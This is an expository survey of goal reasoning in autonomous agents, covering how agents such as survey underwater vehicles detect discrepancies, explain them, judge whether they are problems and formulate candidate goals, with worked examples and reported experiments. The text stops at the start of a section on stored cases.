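# Goal reasoning in autonomous agents: valuing candidate goals and deciding when to change them

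## What goal reasoning is and when an agent needs it

Goal reasoning is the process by which an autonomous agent keeps examining its goals and sometimes replaces them. An agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, an unmanned vehicle or a character in a computer game. Most agents receive their goals from a person, the operator, and only search for ways to reach them, whereas a goal-reasoning agent can also revise the goals. This definition of goal reasoning comes from Aha (2018), *Goal Reasoning*, an article by David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory that introduces the subject and summarises the work of Aha's group.

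An operator might send an unmanned underwater vehicle to survey a region of sea, a routine task in the search for mines. The vehicle surveys the region in parallel strips, out of contact with the operator. Partway through, its sonar picks up the engine of a vessel that the operator did not expect. Later it picks up a second sound, which may be an active sonar ping, a pulse that a vessel emits to find objects by their echo. If it is a ping, the vessel is probably hostile and searching for the vehicle. The vehicle can carry on with the survey, or retreat to a safe point and finish later. Aha describes a trial in Chesapeake Bay in which a small vehicle met a simple version of this situation. The surface vessel was simulated, and its sounds reached the software already labelled as engine noise or pings. With real sensors, the vehicle would first have to identify the second sound.

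### Changing a plan and changing a goal

The vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions. A state is a description of the world at one moment. A goal is a condition that holds in some states and not in others, such as "the region is surveyed". A planner is a program that takes a model of the available actions, the current state and a goal, and returns a plan, which is a series of actions leading to a state where the goal holds. The vehicle's plan is to travel to the edge of the region, run the strips and return to the launch point. Because sensors are unreliable and show only part of the world, an agent usually plans from a belief state, which is what it believes about the world, including its uncertainty. The active goal is the one the agent is currently pursuing. A candidate goal is one it could adopt but has not committed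 to.

Plans often fail, and planning researchers have long worked on replanning, in which the agent finds a new way to reach the same goal. If a current pushes the vehicle off its strip, a new path back is a change of plan. Retreat is a change of goal, because the vehicle is no longer acting to complete the survey. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since someone could describe "retreat, wait, finish the survey" as one long plan for the original goal. The main objection to goal reasoning starts from that idea.

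In *Goal Reasoning*, a workshop volume edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car that begins a turn on a patch of ice and loses its grip. A controller that keeps the goal of following the route turns the wheel further, as it would for any car drifting wide, and the car hits the building on the far corner. A second version suspends that goal and activates its safety goals. It steers in the direction of movement and brakes, misses the turn, stops safely, and then plans a new route to the same destination.

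In that case, the destination stayed the same when the goal changed. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes more generally between an agent's mission, which is its overall purpose, and its goals, which it can gain or alter while the mission stays the same. Some goals are invariant, such as avoiding collisions, and the agent must respect them throughout. Others are transient, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, and the agent generates them as the situation develops, then achieves or abandons them.

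Ordinary planners also create goals of a sort, such as the subgoal of having the key when a door is locked. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues discuss this case in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* and note that people in the field mean something else by goal change. They call a planning problem closed because its goals are given with it, and a goal-reasoning problem open because new goals can enter while the agent is acting. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, objects to the closed view altogether. Cox argues that researchers have spent sixty years representing a problem as a starting state plus a goal state, when a problem is really a state of the world that limits which goals or actions are available to the agent.

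### Two conditions

An agent that can change its own goals is harder to build and vouch for than one with fixed goals. Aha gives two conditions under which this ability may justify the added difficulty.

An agent needs goal reasoning only if its operator is sometimes out of reach. An operator who is always available can watch the situation and issue a new goal whenever one seems right, so the agent only has to plan. Underwater vehicles, for example, may be out of communication for weeks during a mission.

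It must also be infeasible to specify in advance the right goal for every situation. If the designers could do this, they would have a complete function F: S → G, where S is the set of situations the agent can encounter and G is the set of goals, and the agent could look up its goal without any reasoning.

Such a function can be too large to write as a table. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the sea already make more than a million situations. Rules are much more compact, because one rule can cover every situation that contains a ping, but a rule works only where its author foresaw what would matter. Mark Wilson and colleagues, in the volume that Aha and colleagues edited, imagine a vehicle measuring salinity near the surface when a vessel enters the area and stops. If the vessel is friendly, the vehicle might surface and ask it to move. If the waters are contested and the vessel is not friendly,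 the vehicle might halt and fall silent. In open water, it might abandon the measurements and tell its operator about the vessel. The same observation leads to three different goals, depending on facts that the vehicle has to infer, and a long mission will produce more such combinations than anyone will list.

By this test, the Chesapeake Bay trial is weak evidence of a need for goal reasoning. The researchers decided beforehand that the vehicle should retreat from a ping and encoded that decision in its rules. With one vessel and two kinds of sound, a short table would probably have worked as well. The trial is better evidence that goal reasoning software can run on a real vehicle's modest computer than that the vehicle needed it. Aha grants that, in general, the ability to change goals is useful only if the agent meets situations that warrant a change.

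An agent may need goal reasoning even when nothing is hidden or left to chance, although researchers have mostly studied it in settings full of hidden facts and chance events. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues give the example of a classic adventure game, where every action has a predictable effect, the player can see everything relevant, and nothing changes until the player acts. A character may still ask for an object halfway through, which gives the player a new goal of fetching it. Standard planners have no systematic way to adopt that goal. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues therefore argue that planning differs from goal reasoning only in assuming that the goal stays fixed. They also complain, and it seems fair, that the field cannot yet state precisely which features of a problem call for a new goal and which call only for a new plan. They suggest that an agent should check its goals whenever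 a condition it is supposed to maintain no longer holds, but so far this is a definition without an algorithm.

### The goal function and the four-step loop

Michael Cox has given the subject a compact formal statement, which Aha adopts. It is a function

β(s, g) → g′

that takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same as g. For the survey vehicle, β(engine noise, survey) = survey, and β(ping, survey) = retreat. Once the pinging has stopped, β(quiet, retreat) = survey.

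Like the complete function F, β outputs a goal. But F is a finished mapping that the designers supply, while β is whatever computation the agent carries out when the situation arises, and it also takes into account what the agent was already doing. This simple form of β isn't enough for the last of the three cases. "Quiet" and "retreat" don't indicate that there is a half-finished survey to go back to, so the agent must also store its other goals somewhere.

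Goal-driven autonomy, a model from Aha's group, specifies the computation and adds the missing store of goals. With each plan, the planner returns a list of expectations, which describe what the agent should observe after each action. As the plan runs, the agent goes through four steps.

1. Discrepancy detection. The agent compares what it observes with what it expected. The survey plan predicted no other vessel, and the sonar reports a ping.
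2. Explanation. The agent forms a hypothesis about the cause of the discrepancy, here a hostile vessel within range.
3. Goal formulation. From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state, the agent creates a candidate goal, which is to be at the safe point.
4. Goal management. The agent updates its set of candidate goals and selects one to make active. Retreat has the higher priority, so it goes to the planner, which returns a new plan with new expectations.

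When the pinging stops, the agent concludes that the hostile vessel has gone and makes the survey its active goal again. The engine noise is also a discrepancy, which the agent explains by inferring that a vessel is in range, but without a ping it forms no new goal and continues the survey. If it adopted a new goal after every discrepancy, it would make little progress on the survey.

The model fixes the order of the steps and what passes between them but leaves the algorithms open, so any step could be a handful of rules, a search or something the agent has learned. The agent formulates a new goal only when something unexpected happens. This is a limitation because a better goal may become available while everything is going as expected. The model also has no explicit way to revise a goal whose plan has proved unworkable, which led the same group to develop a fuller account of the stages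 in a goal's life.

### The objection from utility

Decision theory offers an alternative in which the agent's goals never change. The agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and a full model of how the world responds to its actions, including chance. At every moment it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A vehicle designed this way would turn away from the ping when retreating had the higher expected utility and return when surveying did, with the same objective throughout.

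Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, demonstrated this objection with a working program. They built a grid game, Harvester World, modelled on three scenarios in which an agent with goal reasoning had earlier outperformed planners without it. Delivering food to a base earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and sharing a cell with an enemy loses 10. Their planner has no goal-reasoning component. Before each move, it samples complete worlds consistent with what it knows, finds the best plan in each, averages the results, and takes the action with the best average. On a strip of ten cells, the harvester set out for food at position 7, discovered food at position 4, and took that to the base instead. On another map, it gave up on food that obstacles had cut off and went for the rest. An observer would naturally call both changes of goal.

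The runs used only one map for each of those two scenarios and ten for the third, and no goal-reasoning agent played Harvester World for comparison. They show that a planner can produce the behaviour, which is enough to refute the claim that goal change requires a separate module. They don't show whether a planner does this as well or as efficiently as a goal-reasoning agent.

The usual reply is that agents have limited computation. Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991, point out that classical decision theory assumes an ideal agent that can weigh every possible course of action before it decides. A real agent may be unable even to list them all, and the world changes while it tries. Their remedy is the intention, a plan of action the agent has committed to. An intention gives the agent its next problem to solve and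 rules out conflicting options. A vehicle committed to retreat only has to find a way to the safe point and need not keep comparing every heading with every possible future of the survey.

In Harvester World, the agent has eight possible actions at each step, so looking ten steps ahead means 8¹⁰ sequences, more than a billion, though many of them lead to the same states. To keep the search fast, Paredes and Ruml let the inner planner consider only a few larger moves that are effectively goals, such as taking the harvester to a particular piece of food. They also accept that very large domains would need several levels of planning, in which a higher planner can set subgoals for a lower one so that each search stays short.

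Goals and utilities can express the same preferences but differ in how easily an agent can compute with them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates the general point with a person who intends to eat out less. The goal of cooking at home more has similar effects but is easier to plan for, because the person can start by thinking of a single dish.

An agent with explicit goals still needs utilities. As Sifakis notes, a model of the world can predict what might happen, but it cannot by itself determine what the agent should do. A vehicle choosing between surveying and retreating still has to compare the value of each. Explicit goals let it make that comparison less often and over fewer options. This case for goal reasoning is more modest than the one some of its advocates have made, and easier to defend.

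### Origins

Researchers worked on the idea under other names well before 2010. Some studied belief-desire-intention agents, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that intentions play a distinct role and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff gave these agents a formal logic and asked how an agent should balance committing to a plan against reconsidering it. Others studied motivated agents, whose internal drives give rise to goals. Coddington's MADbot (2006), a simulated rover, adopted the goal of recharging when its battery fell below half. Cox's *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (2007) described INTRO, an agent that combined a learning system with a planner and could generate its own goals. Aha names this work as a direct inspiration. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha published goal-driven autonomy in 2010, the year of the first workshop on the subject.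 More workshops followed in 2012, 2013, 2015, 2016 and 2017. In the preface to the 2013 papers, Aha and colleagues reported that no mature application yet existed, and five years later Aha still counted only a few applications of any kind.

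## Assessing the situation: noticing, explaining and judging a change

During a long mission, the survey vehicle will detect sounds from fishing boats, whales and its own motor, most of which need no response. Before considering a new goal, the agent has to notice a change, work out what might have caused it, and judge whether it affects the agent's current goals. The four-step loop of goal-driven autonomy has no separate step for judging, and researchers have disagreed about where that task belongs.

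### Expectations and discrepancies

Planners commonly describe a state as a set of facts and treat any fact outside the set as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are facts it adds to the state or deletes from it. If a⁺ is the set of facts that action a adds and a⁻ is the set it deletes, the planner predicts that a will turn state s into

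s′ = (s \ a⁻) ∪ a⁺

where \ removes one set from another and ∪ joins two sets. Applying the formula to each action in turn gives an expected state for every step of the plan. Many planners compute these states anyway while they search, so the expectations cost almost nothing extra.

To find a discrepancy, the agent compares the set of expected facts X with the set of observed facts O. X \ O contains the facts it expected but did not observe, and O \ X contains those it observed but did not expect. Partway through the survey, the vehicle might expect {at strip 2, strip 1 complete} and observe {at strip 2, strip 1 complete, ping}. X \ O is then empty, and O \ X contains the ping. If the sensors show only part of the world, the agent should compute X \ O only over facts it has checked, since a fact it cannot observe may still be true.

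A vehicle that should travel at 1.5 metres per second will almost never have a measured speed of exactly 1.5, so the agent needs a tolerance when it compares measured values with expected ones. Suppose the agent takes one reading a second, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. A piece of fishing net then slows the vehicle to 1.3 metres per second.

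| Tolerance (m/s) | False alarms per hour of normal travel | Chance that one reading reveals the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | about 1,140 | 84% |
| ±0.2 | about 160 | 50% |
| ±0.3 | about 10 | 16% |

No tolerance in the table is satisfactory, but the agent can do better by averaging its readings. The mean of 25 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so a tolerance of ±0.1 on the mean would almost never raise a false alarm and would almost always reveal the slowdown. Averaging adds a delay of 25 seconds, and it works only if the errors are independent. It can't correct a badly calibrated sensor, which is wrong by the same amount every time. Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015), in *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes*, take a statistical approach of this kind with robots whose actions have variable outcomes. Their monitor looks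 for statistically significant differences between the robot's model and the world, and then for the situations in which they occur.

A single tolerance also suits some parts of a plan better than others. A vehicle slows down and swings wide in a turn, so a tolerance that is right for a straight strip will produce false alarms in the turns at each end. Mark Wilson, James McMahon and David Aha addressed this problem in 2014 with PHOBOS, a planner for underwater vehicles. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) explains that PHOBOS gives a lower and an upper bound for continuous quantities such as speed, instead of one precise prediction. Variations inside the bounds don't trigger reasoning about goals. This reduces false alarms during complicated movements, but a range wide enough for every normal turn will also hide a mild fault during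 a turn.

Aha defines expectations more generally, as a probability distribution over the states that could follow each action. An agent can then count an observation as a discrepancy when its probability under that distribution is very low. A single probability threshold replaces a separate tolerance for each quantity, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

Expectations can also describe the situation at a higher level. Earlier agents for the strategy game StarCraft formed expectations about individual units, but the agent in Dustin Dannenhauer's *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (2016) can expect, for example, to control regions 5 and 6 of the map. It controls a region if it has at least one unit there and owns every unit there. The arrival of one enemy scout therefore violates the expectation, but the loss of one soldier among several does not. A reasoning program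 checks the expectation against the facts of the game and returns the facts that conflict with it, which the agent can use to start explaining the violation.

### What to check, and how often

An agent that compares whole states notices many differences, most of them irrelevant to its plan. Sensing also uses power and time. Dustin Dannenhauer and colleagues compare several ways of narrowing what the agent checks. One of their test worlds, Marsworld, is a grid in which an agent makes a signal by activating enough beacons, flares or fires. Suppose the agent needs three beacons on at once. It has switched on two and is walking to the third when the first fails, out of sight.

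The narrowest useful check covers only the preconditions and effects of the next action. The agent confirms that it has reached the third beacon and that the beacon has come on. It then concludes that it has made the signal, even though only two beacons are working. Many plan-execution systems check this way by default.

At the other extreme, the agent can keep checking everything it has seen. It will find the dead beacon, but it will also spend effort looking at flares and woodpiles that have nothing to do with the plan.

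Between these lies a check on accumulated effects, which Dannenhauer and colleagues call informed expectations. The agent starts with an empty set and updates it after each action with the same formula that predicts states:

C₀ = ∅,  Cₖ = (Cₖ₋₁ \ aₖ⁻) ∪ aₖ⁺

The set starts empty, so it contains only facts that the agent's actions made true and did not later undo. In the example, these are the two working beacons and the agent's position.

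A fourth method, goal regression, works backwards from the goal. If R′ is the set of facts needed after action a, the set needed before it is

R = (R′ \ a⁺) ∪ pre(a)

where pre(a) is the set of preconditions. The goal is {beacon 1 on, beacon 2 on, beacon 3 on}. Stepping back over "switch on beacon 3" gives {beacon 1 on, beacon 2 on, at beacon 3}, and stepping back over the walk replaces "at beacon 3" with the agent's current position. This is the smallest set that guarantees the rest of the plan will work. Accumulated effects can include more than that, such as a fire the agent lit earlier and no longer needs. But if the third beacon turns out to be broken and the agent has to plan again, the fire may become useful, while the regressed set belongs to a plan that the agent has abandoned.

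Dannenhauer and colleagues tested every method except goal regression, which needs a complete plan to work back from. Their agents had to explore and could not plan that far ahead. In Marsworld, an agent sees its own square and the four adjacent ones without penalty, but incurs a one-unit penalty for checking any object out of view. In the second world, Blockscraft, the agent builds a tower of ten blocks while other agents add and remove blocks, and it sees only the top two blocks of each tower without penalty.

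The first experiment used 1,000 random scenarios in each world, and the agents could not verify a goal before declaring it achieved. Agents that checked only the next action failed to achieve most of their goals. Agents that checked accumulated effects achieved all of their goals, as did agents that checked everything they had seen, but checking accumulated effects took far less sensing.

In the second experiment, the world changed faster and the agents could check whether they had achieved their goals. An agent that found its goal unmet carried on, so all the agents eventually succeeded and differed only in how much sensing they did. The table gives the average amount of sensing over 1,000 scenarios, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

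| What the agent checks before it believes the goal achieved | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions of the next action | 15.05 | 13.26 |
| Preconditions and effects of the next action | 15.68 | 16.04 |
| Accumulated effects, after every action | 9.63 | 20.38 |
| Accumulated effects, every 2 actions | 5.12 | 11.50 |
| Accumulated effects, every 5 actions | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| Accumulated effects, every 10 actions | 4.39 | 6.13 |
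| Accumulated effects, every 20 actions | 7.34 | 8.11 |

Checking every five actions took a third as much effort as checking after every action in Marsworld, and less than a quarter as much in Blockscraft. Checking even less often increased the effort, because the agent kept working towards a goal that had already been undone and had to repeat the final verification.

The best interval between checks depends on the environment. Dannenhauer and colleagues expect faster-changing worlds to need more frequent checks, but they have not tested this. They also prove that finding the way to sense that takes the least effort is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a plan with no more than a given number of steps. No efficient general method is known for either problem, so a simple rule such as "every five actions" is a reasonable substitute. Such a rule is less reasonable when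 noticing a change late is dangerous. In both test worlds, an agent that learns of a change late loses only effort, but a vehicle that learns late of a hostile vessel may not survive.

Accumulated effects pose another difficulty for the survey vehicle. They include only the results of its own actions, and none of its actions produces a ping. If the vehicle relied on them alone, it would complete its strips without ever registering a discrepancy. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila (2018), in *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, warn generally that an agent with overly narrow expectations may miss discrepancies it needs to detect. The usual remedy is to monitor certain variables constantly, whatever the current plan. The designers have to choose these variables, as the designers of one air combat agent did when they listed discrepancies.

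### Finding explanations

The right response to a discrepancy usually depends on its cause. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Zohreh Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) gives an example from the game Minecraft, in which a character on its way to cut wood suddenly loses health. A skeleton archer may have shot it, in which case it has an enemy to deal with, or it may have set off an arrow trap, which it then has to avoid.

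To find such causes, their agent uses DiscoverHistory, a program that Matthew Molineaux and colleagues published in 2012. It reasons by abduction, which means inferring something that would explain an observation. It takes the observations and actions of the run so far, in order, and looks for inconsistencies, such as an action that should have left a fact false followed by an observation that the fact is true. It can repair such an inconsistency by inserting an unseen event that made the fact true in the meantime, or by revising an assumption about the initial state.

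In this model, an event occurs whenever its preconditions hold. A skeleton attack requires a skeleton in an adjacent square, so if the program inserts the attack, it must also assume a skeleton that the agent never saw. If that assumption conflicts with other observations, the program has to repair the conflicts or try something else. When the history is consistent again, the inserted events and revised assumptions form the explanation. The survey vehicle could explain the ping by inserting events in which a hostile vessel arrived and then switched on its sonar, or by revising an initial belief and assuming that a research ship with an echo sounder had been in the region from the start.

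The number of possible histories grows quickly, so the search needs heuristics to limit it to plausible ones. Aha adds that the search may also revise the agent's model of how other agents behave, and that an agent can learn from such revisions and apply them to similar events later. In the workshop volume that Aha and colleagues edited, Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simpler way of learning, used by the simulated car that skidded on ice. The car compared the situation in which it lost control with those in which it had kept control, identified the ice as the difference, and drove around the next patch.

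Another approach is to retrieve a ready-made explanation. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with a library of explanation patterns, which are causal templates with blanks for the particulars. One pattern explains a mine in an unexpected place as the result of an enemy submarine coming to that location and laying it. When the agent detects such a mine, a program called Meta-AQUA matches the observation to the pattern and fills in the blanks. Looking up a pattern avoids an open-ended search, but someone has to write each pattern beforehand. DiscoverHistory can combine events in ways its designers did not foresee, but it too needs a model of every event it proposes, so neither program can suggest a kind of cause missing from its knowledge.

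Several explanations often fit the same problem. Kondrakunta and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent retrieves exactly one explanation for each. Zohreh Dannenhauer and colleagues let the Minecraft character keep both explanations. The agent ranks them by how likely or dangerous they seem, forms a goal for each, and acts on the first while watching for evidence about the others. It switches to the goal of dealing with traps if it sees one, and drops the goal of dealing with a skeleton if it learns that none is nearby. In their tests, this agent outperformed one that formed explanations but did not keep monitoring them.

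### Weighing rival explanations

Sorting explanations tells the agent which one to try first, but not how much confidence to place in it. Probabilities can do that. Suppose that before the survey vehicle hears a ping, the chance that the unknown vessel is hostile is 0.05. During a listening period, the sonar software reports a ping with probability 0.9 if the vessel is hostile and with probability 0.1 if it is not. The false reports may come from an echo sounder, an animal or a classification error. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence,

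P(hostile | ping) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

The result is low because harmless vessels are much more common than hostile ones, even though the detector is right nine times out of ten. Among 1,000 vessels, 50 would be hostile, and 45 of those would produce a reported ping. The 950 harmless vessels would produce another 95, so only 45 of the 140 reports, or about 32%, would come from a hostile vessel.

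A second report from another listening period raises the probability to 0.81. A period of silence after the first report brings it back to 0.05. Both calculations assume that the errors in different periods are independent. A nearby whale that causes one false report may well cause another, in which case the true probability after two reports would be lower than 0.81.

An agent that keeps only its most probable explanation loses most of this information. After one ping, "harmless" has a probability of 0.68, so the agent continues the survey as if there were no danger. If it then discards that result and resets the probability of "hostile" to 0.05, the second ping raises it only to 0.32, and the agent will keep choosing "harmless" however many pings it hears. An agent that instead chooses the explanation that best predicts the ping will pick "hostile" immediately, because 0.9 is greater than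 0.1, and 95 of its 140 retreats will be unnecessary.

The choice of a single explanation also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the designer lists an echo sounder, an animal and a classification error separately, and all three are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.23. "Hostile" then becomes the leading explanation at 0.32, although nothing about the sea or the evidence has changed. An agent that keeps the whole distribution avoids this problem because it can add the probabilities of the three harmless causes.

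The main difficulty with the Bayesian method is getting reliable numbers. Tests can measure how often the software reports a false ping, but there may be little data on how often hostile vessels appear, and the result depends heavily on that prior. A prior of 0.01 would give a probability of 0.08 after one ping, and a prior of 0.2 would give 0.69. The rule also cannot assign a probability to a cause that nobody has listed, so it complements abductive search but cannot replace it. Whether a probability of 0.32 justifies a retreat depends on what the vehicle stands to lose, and it may be worth listening for longer before acting.

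### Anomalies and problems

An agent that has correctly explained a change may not need to do anything about it. Kondrakunta and colleagues use "anomaly" for any discrepancy, and "problem" for an anomaly that requires a response if the agent is to meet its goals. Loud music next door is a problem for a student revising for an exam, but not for one doing laundry. *Noting Anomalies in Streams of Symbolic Predicates Using A-Distance* adds that a genuine problem may be irrelevant to a particular agent.

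Kondrakunta and colleagues turn this into a formal test. A discrepancy d is a problem if it meets three conditions.

1. It restricts one of the agent's existing goals, meaning that no plan can achieve that goal without removing d.
2. The agent has an explanation that traces d to a root cause.
3. The root cause is not something the agent itself intended.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated harbour. An underwater vehicle has to clear mines from two marked areas in a shipping lane, after which six ships will try to pass. It also encounters unexpected mines elsewhere, but only those inside the lane endanger the ships. The researchers compared three agents. One cleared only the unexpected mines that lay in the lane, another cleared every mine it met, and the third ignored all unexpected mines. They gave the agents a head start of 0 to 2 seconds of simulated time over the ships and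 averaged ten runs per scenario.

With no head start, few ships got through with any of the agents. With a head start of half a second or one second, the selective agent did only slightly better than the one that cleared everything, on average across mine densities. At medium and high densities, where the agent that cleared everything wasted more time outside the lane, the gap was two ships out of six. All three agents had finished after 1.5 seconds, and a longer head start made no difference.

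The second test was a simulated institution whose head enacts policies to raise its reputation. Each policy costs $25 from an initial budget of $4,000 and adds five points to the reputation if the employees accept it. Sometimes they object, with an intensity between 1 and 100, and the head can pay to settle the dispute. One agent settled every dispute and was slightly ahead for a while, but by about the 140th policy it had run out of money and its reputation began to fall. The selective agent, which settled only disputes with an intensity of 35 or more, still had money at that point. An agent that ignored every dispute had a negative reputation by the 50th policy.

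Both tests suggest that selectivity helps when time or money is short, and Kondrakunta and colleagues accept that an agent with infinite resources would not need it. The tests are weaker evidence that an agent can recognise problems for itself. The rule that treated an intensity of 35 as serious matched the simulation exactly: the penalty for ignoring a dispute was 0.34 points at intensity 34, 0.70 at 35 and 15 at 100. In the harbour, the explanation pattern already included the condition that the mine must lie in the lane. The agents applied their designers' distinctions and did not carry out the general test, which would require proving that no plan can achieve a goal while the discrepancy remains, a proof that can be as hard as planning itself.

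Taken literally, the formal test would also miss cases that matter. The harbour vehicle's listed goals are to clear the first area, clear the second and return home. A stray mine in the lane between the two areas makes none of these impossible. However, it threatens the safe passage of the ships, which is the purpose of the mission but not a listed goal. Similarly, the survey vehicle might well finish its survey with a hostile vessel nearby, so a plan that achieves its goal still exists and the test would not count the ping as a problem. The vehicle needs either a standing goal of staying safe or a test that responds to increased risk as well as impossibility.

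Risk also depends on where the vessel is going. In Wilson and Aha's (2021) *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, surveying a region becomes riskier if another vessel is likely to enter it during the survey, so the same vessel could make one strip riskier to survey without affecting the next. Wilson and Aha also list questions that a survey vehicle should consider when another vessel intrudes: whether a collision is likely, whether it needs a better estimate of the vessel's position and speed or of its type, and how much additional danger it would incur by manoeuvring to find out.

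Other agents make the judgement at a different stage. ARTUE, the first goal-driven autonomy agent, explains every anomaly and decides whether to respond only when it formulates goals. An agent that Héctor Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built in 2010 for a team shooting game ignored anomalies as long as its score was rising. This takes little computation and suits a game in which the score soon reflects any trouble. It would work badly for the survey vehicle, because the number of completed strips keeps rising until an attack.

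### Opportunities

An agent that checks anomalies only for threats, and discards the rest, will miss opportunities. Bobrow and colleagues point out that surprises can be positive, as when an agent finds fuel or an object it needs for a suspended goal. They suggest that the agent could then bring that goal to the foreground, much as the skidding car activated its safety goals.

An agent can also miss an opportunity earlier, by failing to notice it. When the harvester in Paredes and Ruml's grid game discovered nearer food, all the preconditions of its original plan still held, so an agent that checked only whether its plan still worked would have walked past that food.

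Some reasons to change goals involve no surprise, such as a battery running low when the planner predicted it would. Coddington's rover handled this by monitoring its battery level directly. The same method works for opportunities that designers can specify in advance, such as fuel or a nearby object of a known type. To recognise opportunities they didn't specify, the agent has to compare what it could now achieve with what it is already doing, even when its plan is going as expected.

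## Producing candidate goals

Once the survey vehicle has inferred that a hostile vessel may be nearby, it needs a goal for its response. Creating that goal is called goal formulation. An agent can choose only among the goals it has formulated. In the 2013 volume edited by Aha and colleagues, Swaroop Vattam and colleagues surveyed methods for formulating goals. An agent may follow a rule, work back from an explanation, respond to a standing need, or reuse a goal from a similar case.

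### Rules

The simplest method links a condition directly to a goal. When a helicopter's low-fuel light flashes, for example, the agent flying it formulates the goal of refuelling. A rule for the survey vehicle might be:

```
if the sonar reports a ping
   and the agent believes a hostile vessel is in range
then formulate "be at the safe point", with high priority
```

The goal-driven autonomy agent ARTUE used rules of this kind, which its designers called principles. A rule's condition can refer to something the agent has inferred, and a single rule can cover objects that the designers did not know about. The mobile robot in *Dora The Explorer* (Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues, 2010) forms a goal to explore each new room it detects.

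Rules are fast and easy to inspect, and the designers know in advance every kind of goal the agent can adopt. But as Cox argues in the 2013 volume, even if engineers could list every relevant goal and its conditions, new technology could make the list outdated. For example, the rule above would never apply to a hostile vessel that searched silently, with a camera instead of sonar.

### Removing the cause

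Cox's alternative is to derive the goal from the explanation. Suppose a baby who is normally calm starts to cry in public, and the mother explains the crying by hunger:

hungry(baby) → cry(baby)

The left side of the explanation is the cause, hungry(baby). Negating it gives the goal ¬hungry(baby), and the mother plans to feed the baby. Nobody had to write a rule linking crying to feeding, and the same step works for any explanation of this form.

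Most explanations contain several causes. Cox imagines a logistics company whose planes stay full after landing because the workers who unload them are on strike over low pay and bad conditions. Depending on which part of the explanation the managers negate, their goal could be to bring in other workers, raise pay or improve conditions. If they negate the workers' belief that conditions are bad, they might even misinform the workers. The managers could estimate the cost of a plan for each goal, but Cox objects that they would be planning before they had a goal. Cox would rather ask the narrower question of why the workers stopped unloading planes. They used to do it for the same pay, so pay doesn't explain the change, and the conditions are the more likely cause.

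This question identifies the cause that changed, which the agent may not be able to remove. The survey vehicle can't undo the arrival of a hostile vessel. But if the explanation includes the fact "the vehicle is within the vessel's range", the vehicle can make that false by moving away. The method gives a usable goal only if the designers' causal model describes the danger using conditions the agent can change.

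Cox reports a test in a simulated world where an agent builds houses from blocks and a hidden arsonist sets some of them alight. One version of the agent had learned from examples which goal to adopt in each state, and it put out fires. The other explained the fires and set itself the goal of catching the arsonist. Over 1,000 time steps, the first version did 54.2% better on average than an agent that generated no goals, and the second did 245.4% better. The test world favoured the second version, because one arrest prevented all further fires. Explaining the fires would have helped much less if each had had a separate cause.

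### Standing drives

An agent can also have drives, or motives, which are lasting concerns such as keeping its battery charged. It monitors a variable for each drive and formulates a goal when the variable leaves its acceptable range. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (Hawes, 2011) observes that much more research addresses how to achieve goals than how and why a machine should generate them.

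Coddington, in *Motivations for MADbot*, gives the simulated rover four drives with numerical thresholds:

| Variable | Condition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | below 40 units | recharge |
| Time since last panorama | above 100 units | take a panoramic image |
| Distance since last position fix | above 60 units | fix position again |
| Free image storage | below 10 units | send images to the lander |

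These drives keep the rover doing useful work when it has finished its instructions and cannot reach its controllers. Coddington's worked example also shows how a threshold can fail. The rover starts with 100 units of charge and two objects to photograph. On its way to the second object, its charge falls to 30, and it formulates the goal of recharging. By Coddington's figures, it had been at a recharging point one move earlier with exactly 40 units left, but drove on because its charge was not yet below the threshold.

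Coddington describes a more serious problem, the delay between formulating a goal and achieving it. The rover's planner has no model of battery use and often puts a new goal at the end of the plan. In this case, the rover would photograph the second object before recharging. That would leave it with 15 units of charge, but it needs 20 to get back to the recharging point.

A higher threshold would help, as would a planner that treated the limits as constraints. When Coddington put all four drives into the planning model, two of three planners found no plan, and the third found one with redundant actions. Coddington therefore suggests having the planner handle battery charge and position, because neglecting them may leave the rover stranded or lost, while the other two drives continue to generate goals.

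Drives can also depend on the time. Timothy Norman and Derek Long's *Goal Creation in Motivated Agents* (1994) distinguishes goals that an agent creates in reaction to a situation from those it creates in anticipation of one. Their *Alarms* (1995) gives the example of a warehouse agent that restocks a commodity every Thursday and normally doesn't need to consider it on other days.

For the survey vehicle, a safety drive could monitor the estimated probability that a nearby vessel is hostile and formulate the goal of retreat when that probability exceeds 0.2. A single ping would trigger this goal, since it raised the probability from 0.05 to about 0.32. The drive would be more general than a rule about pings because it would respond to any evidence that changed the estimate, but it would still cover only a danger that the designers chose to measure. Deciding how much weight each drive should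 have relative to the others is part of valuation.

### Stored cases

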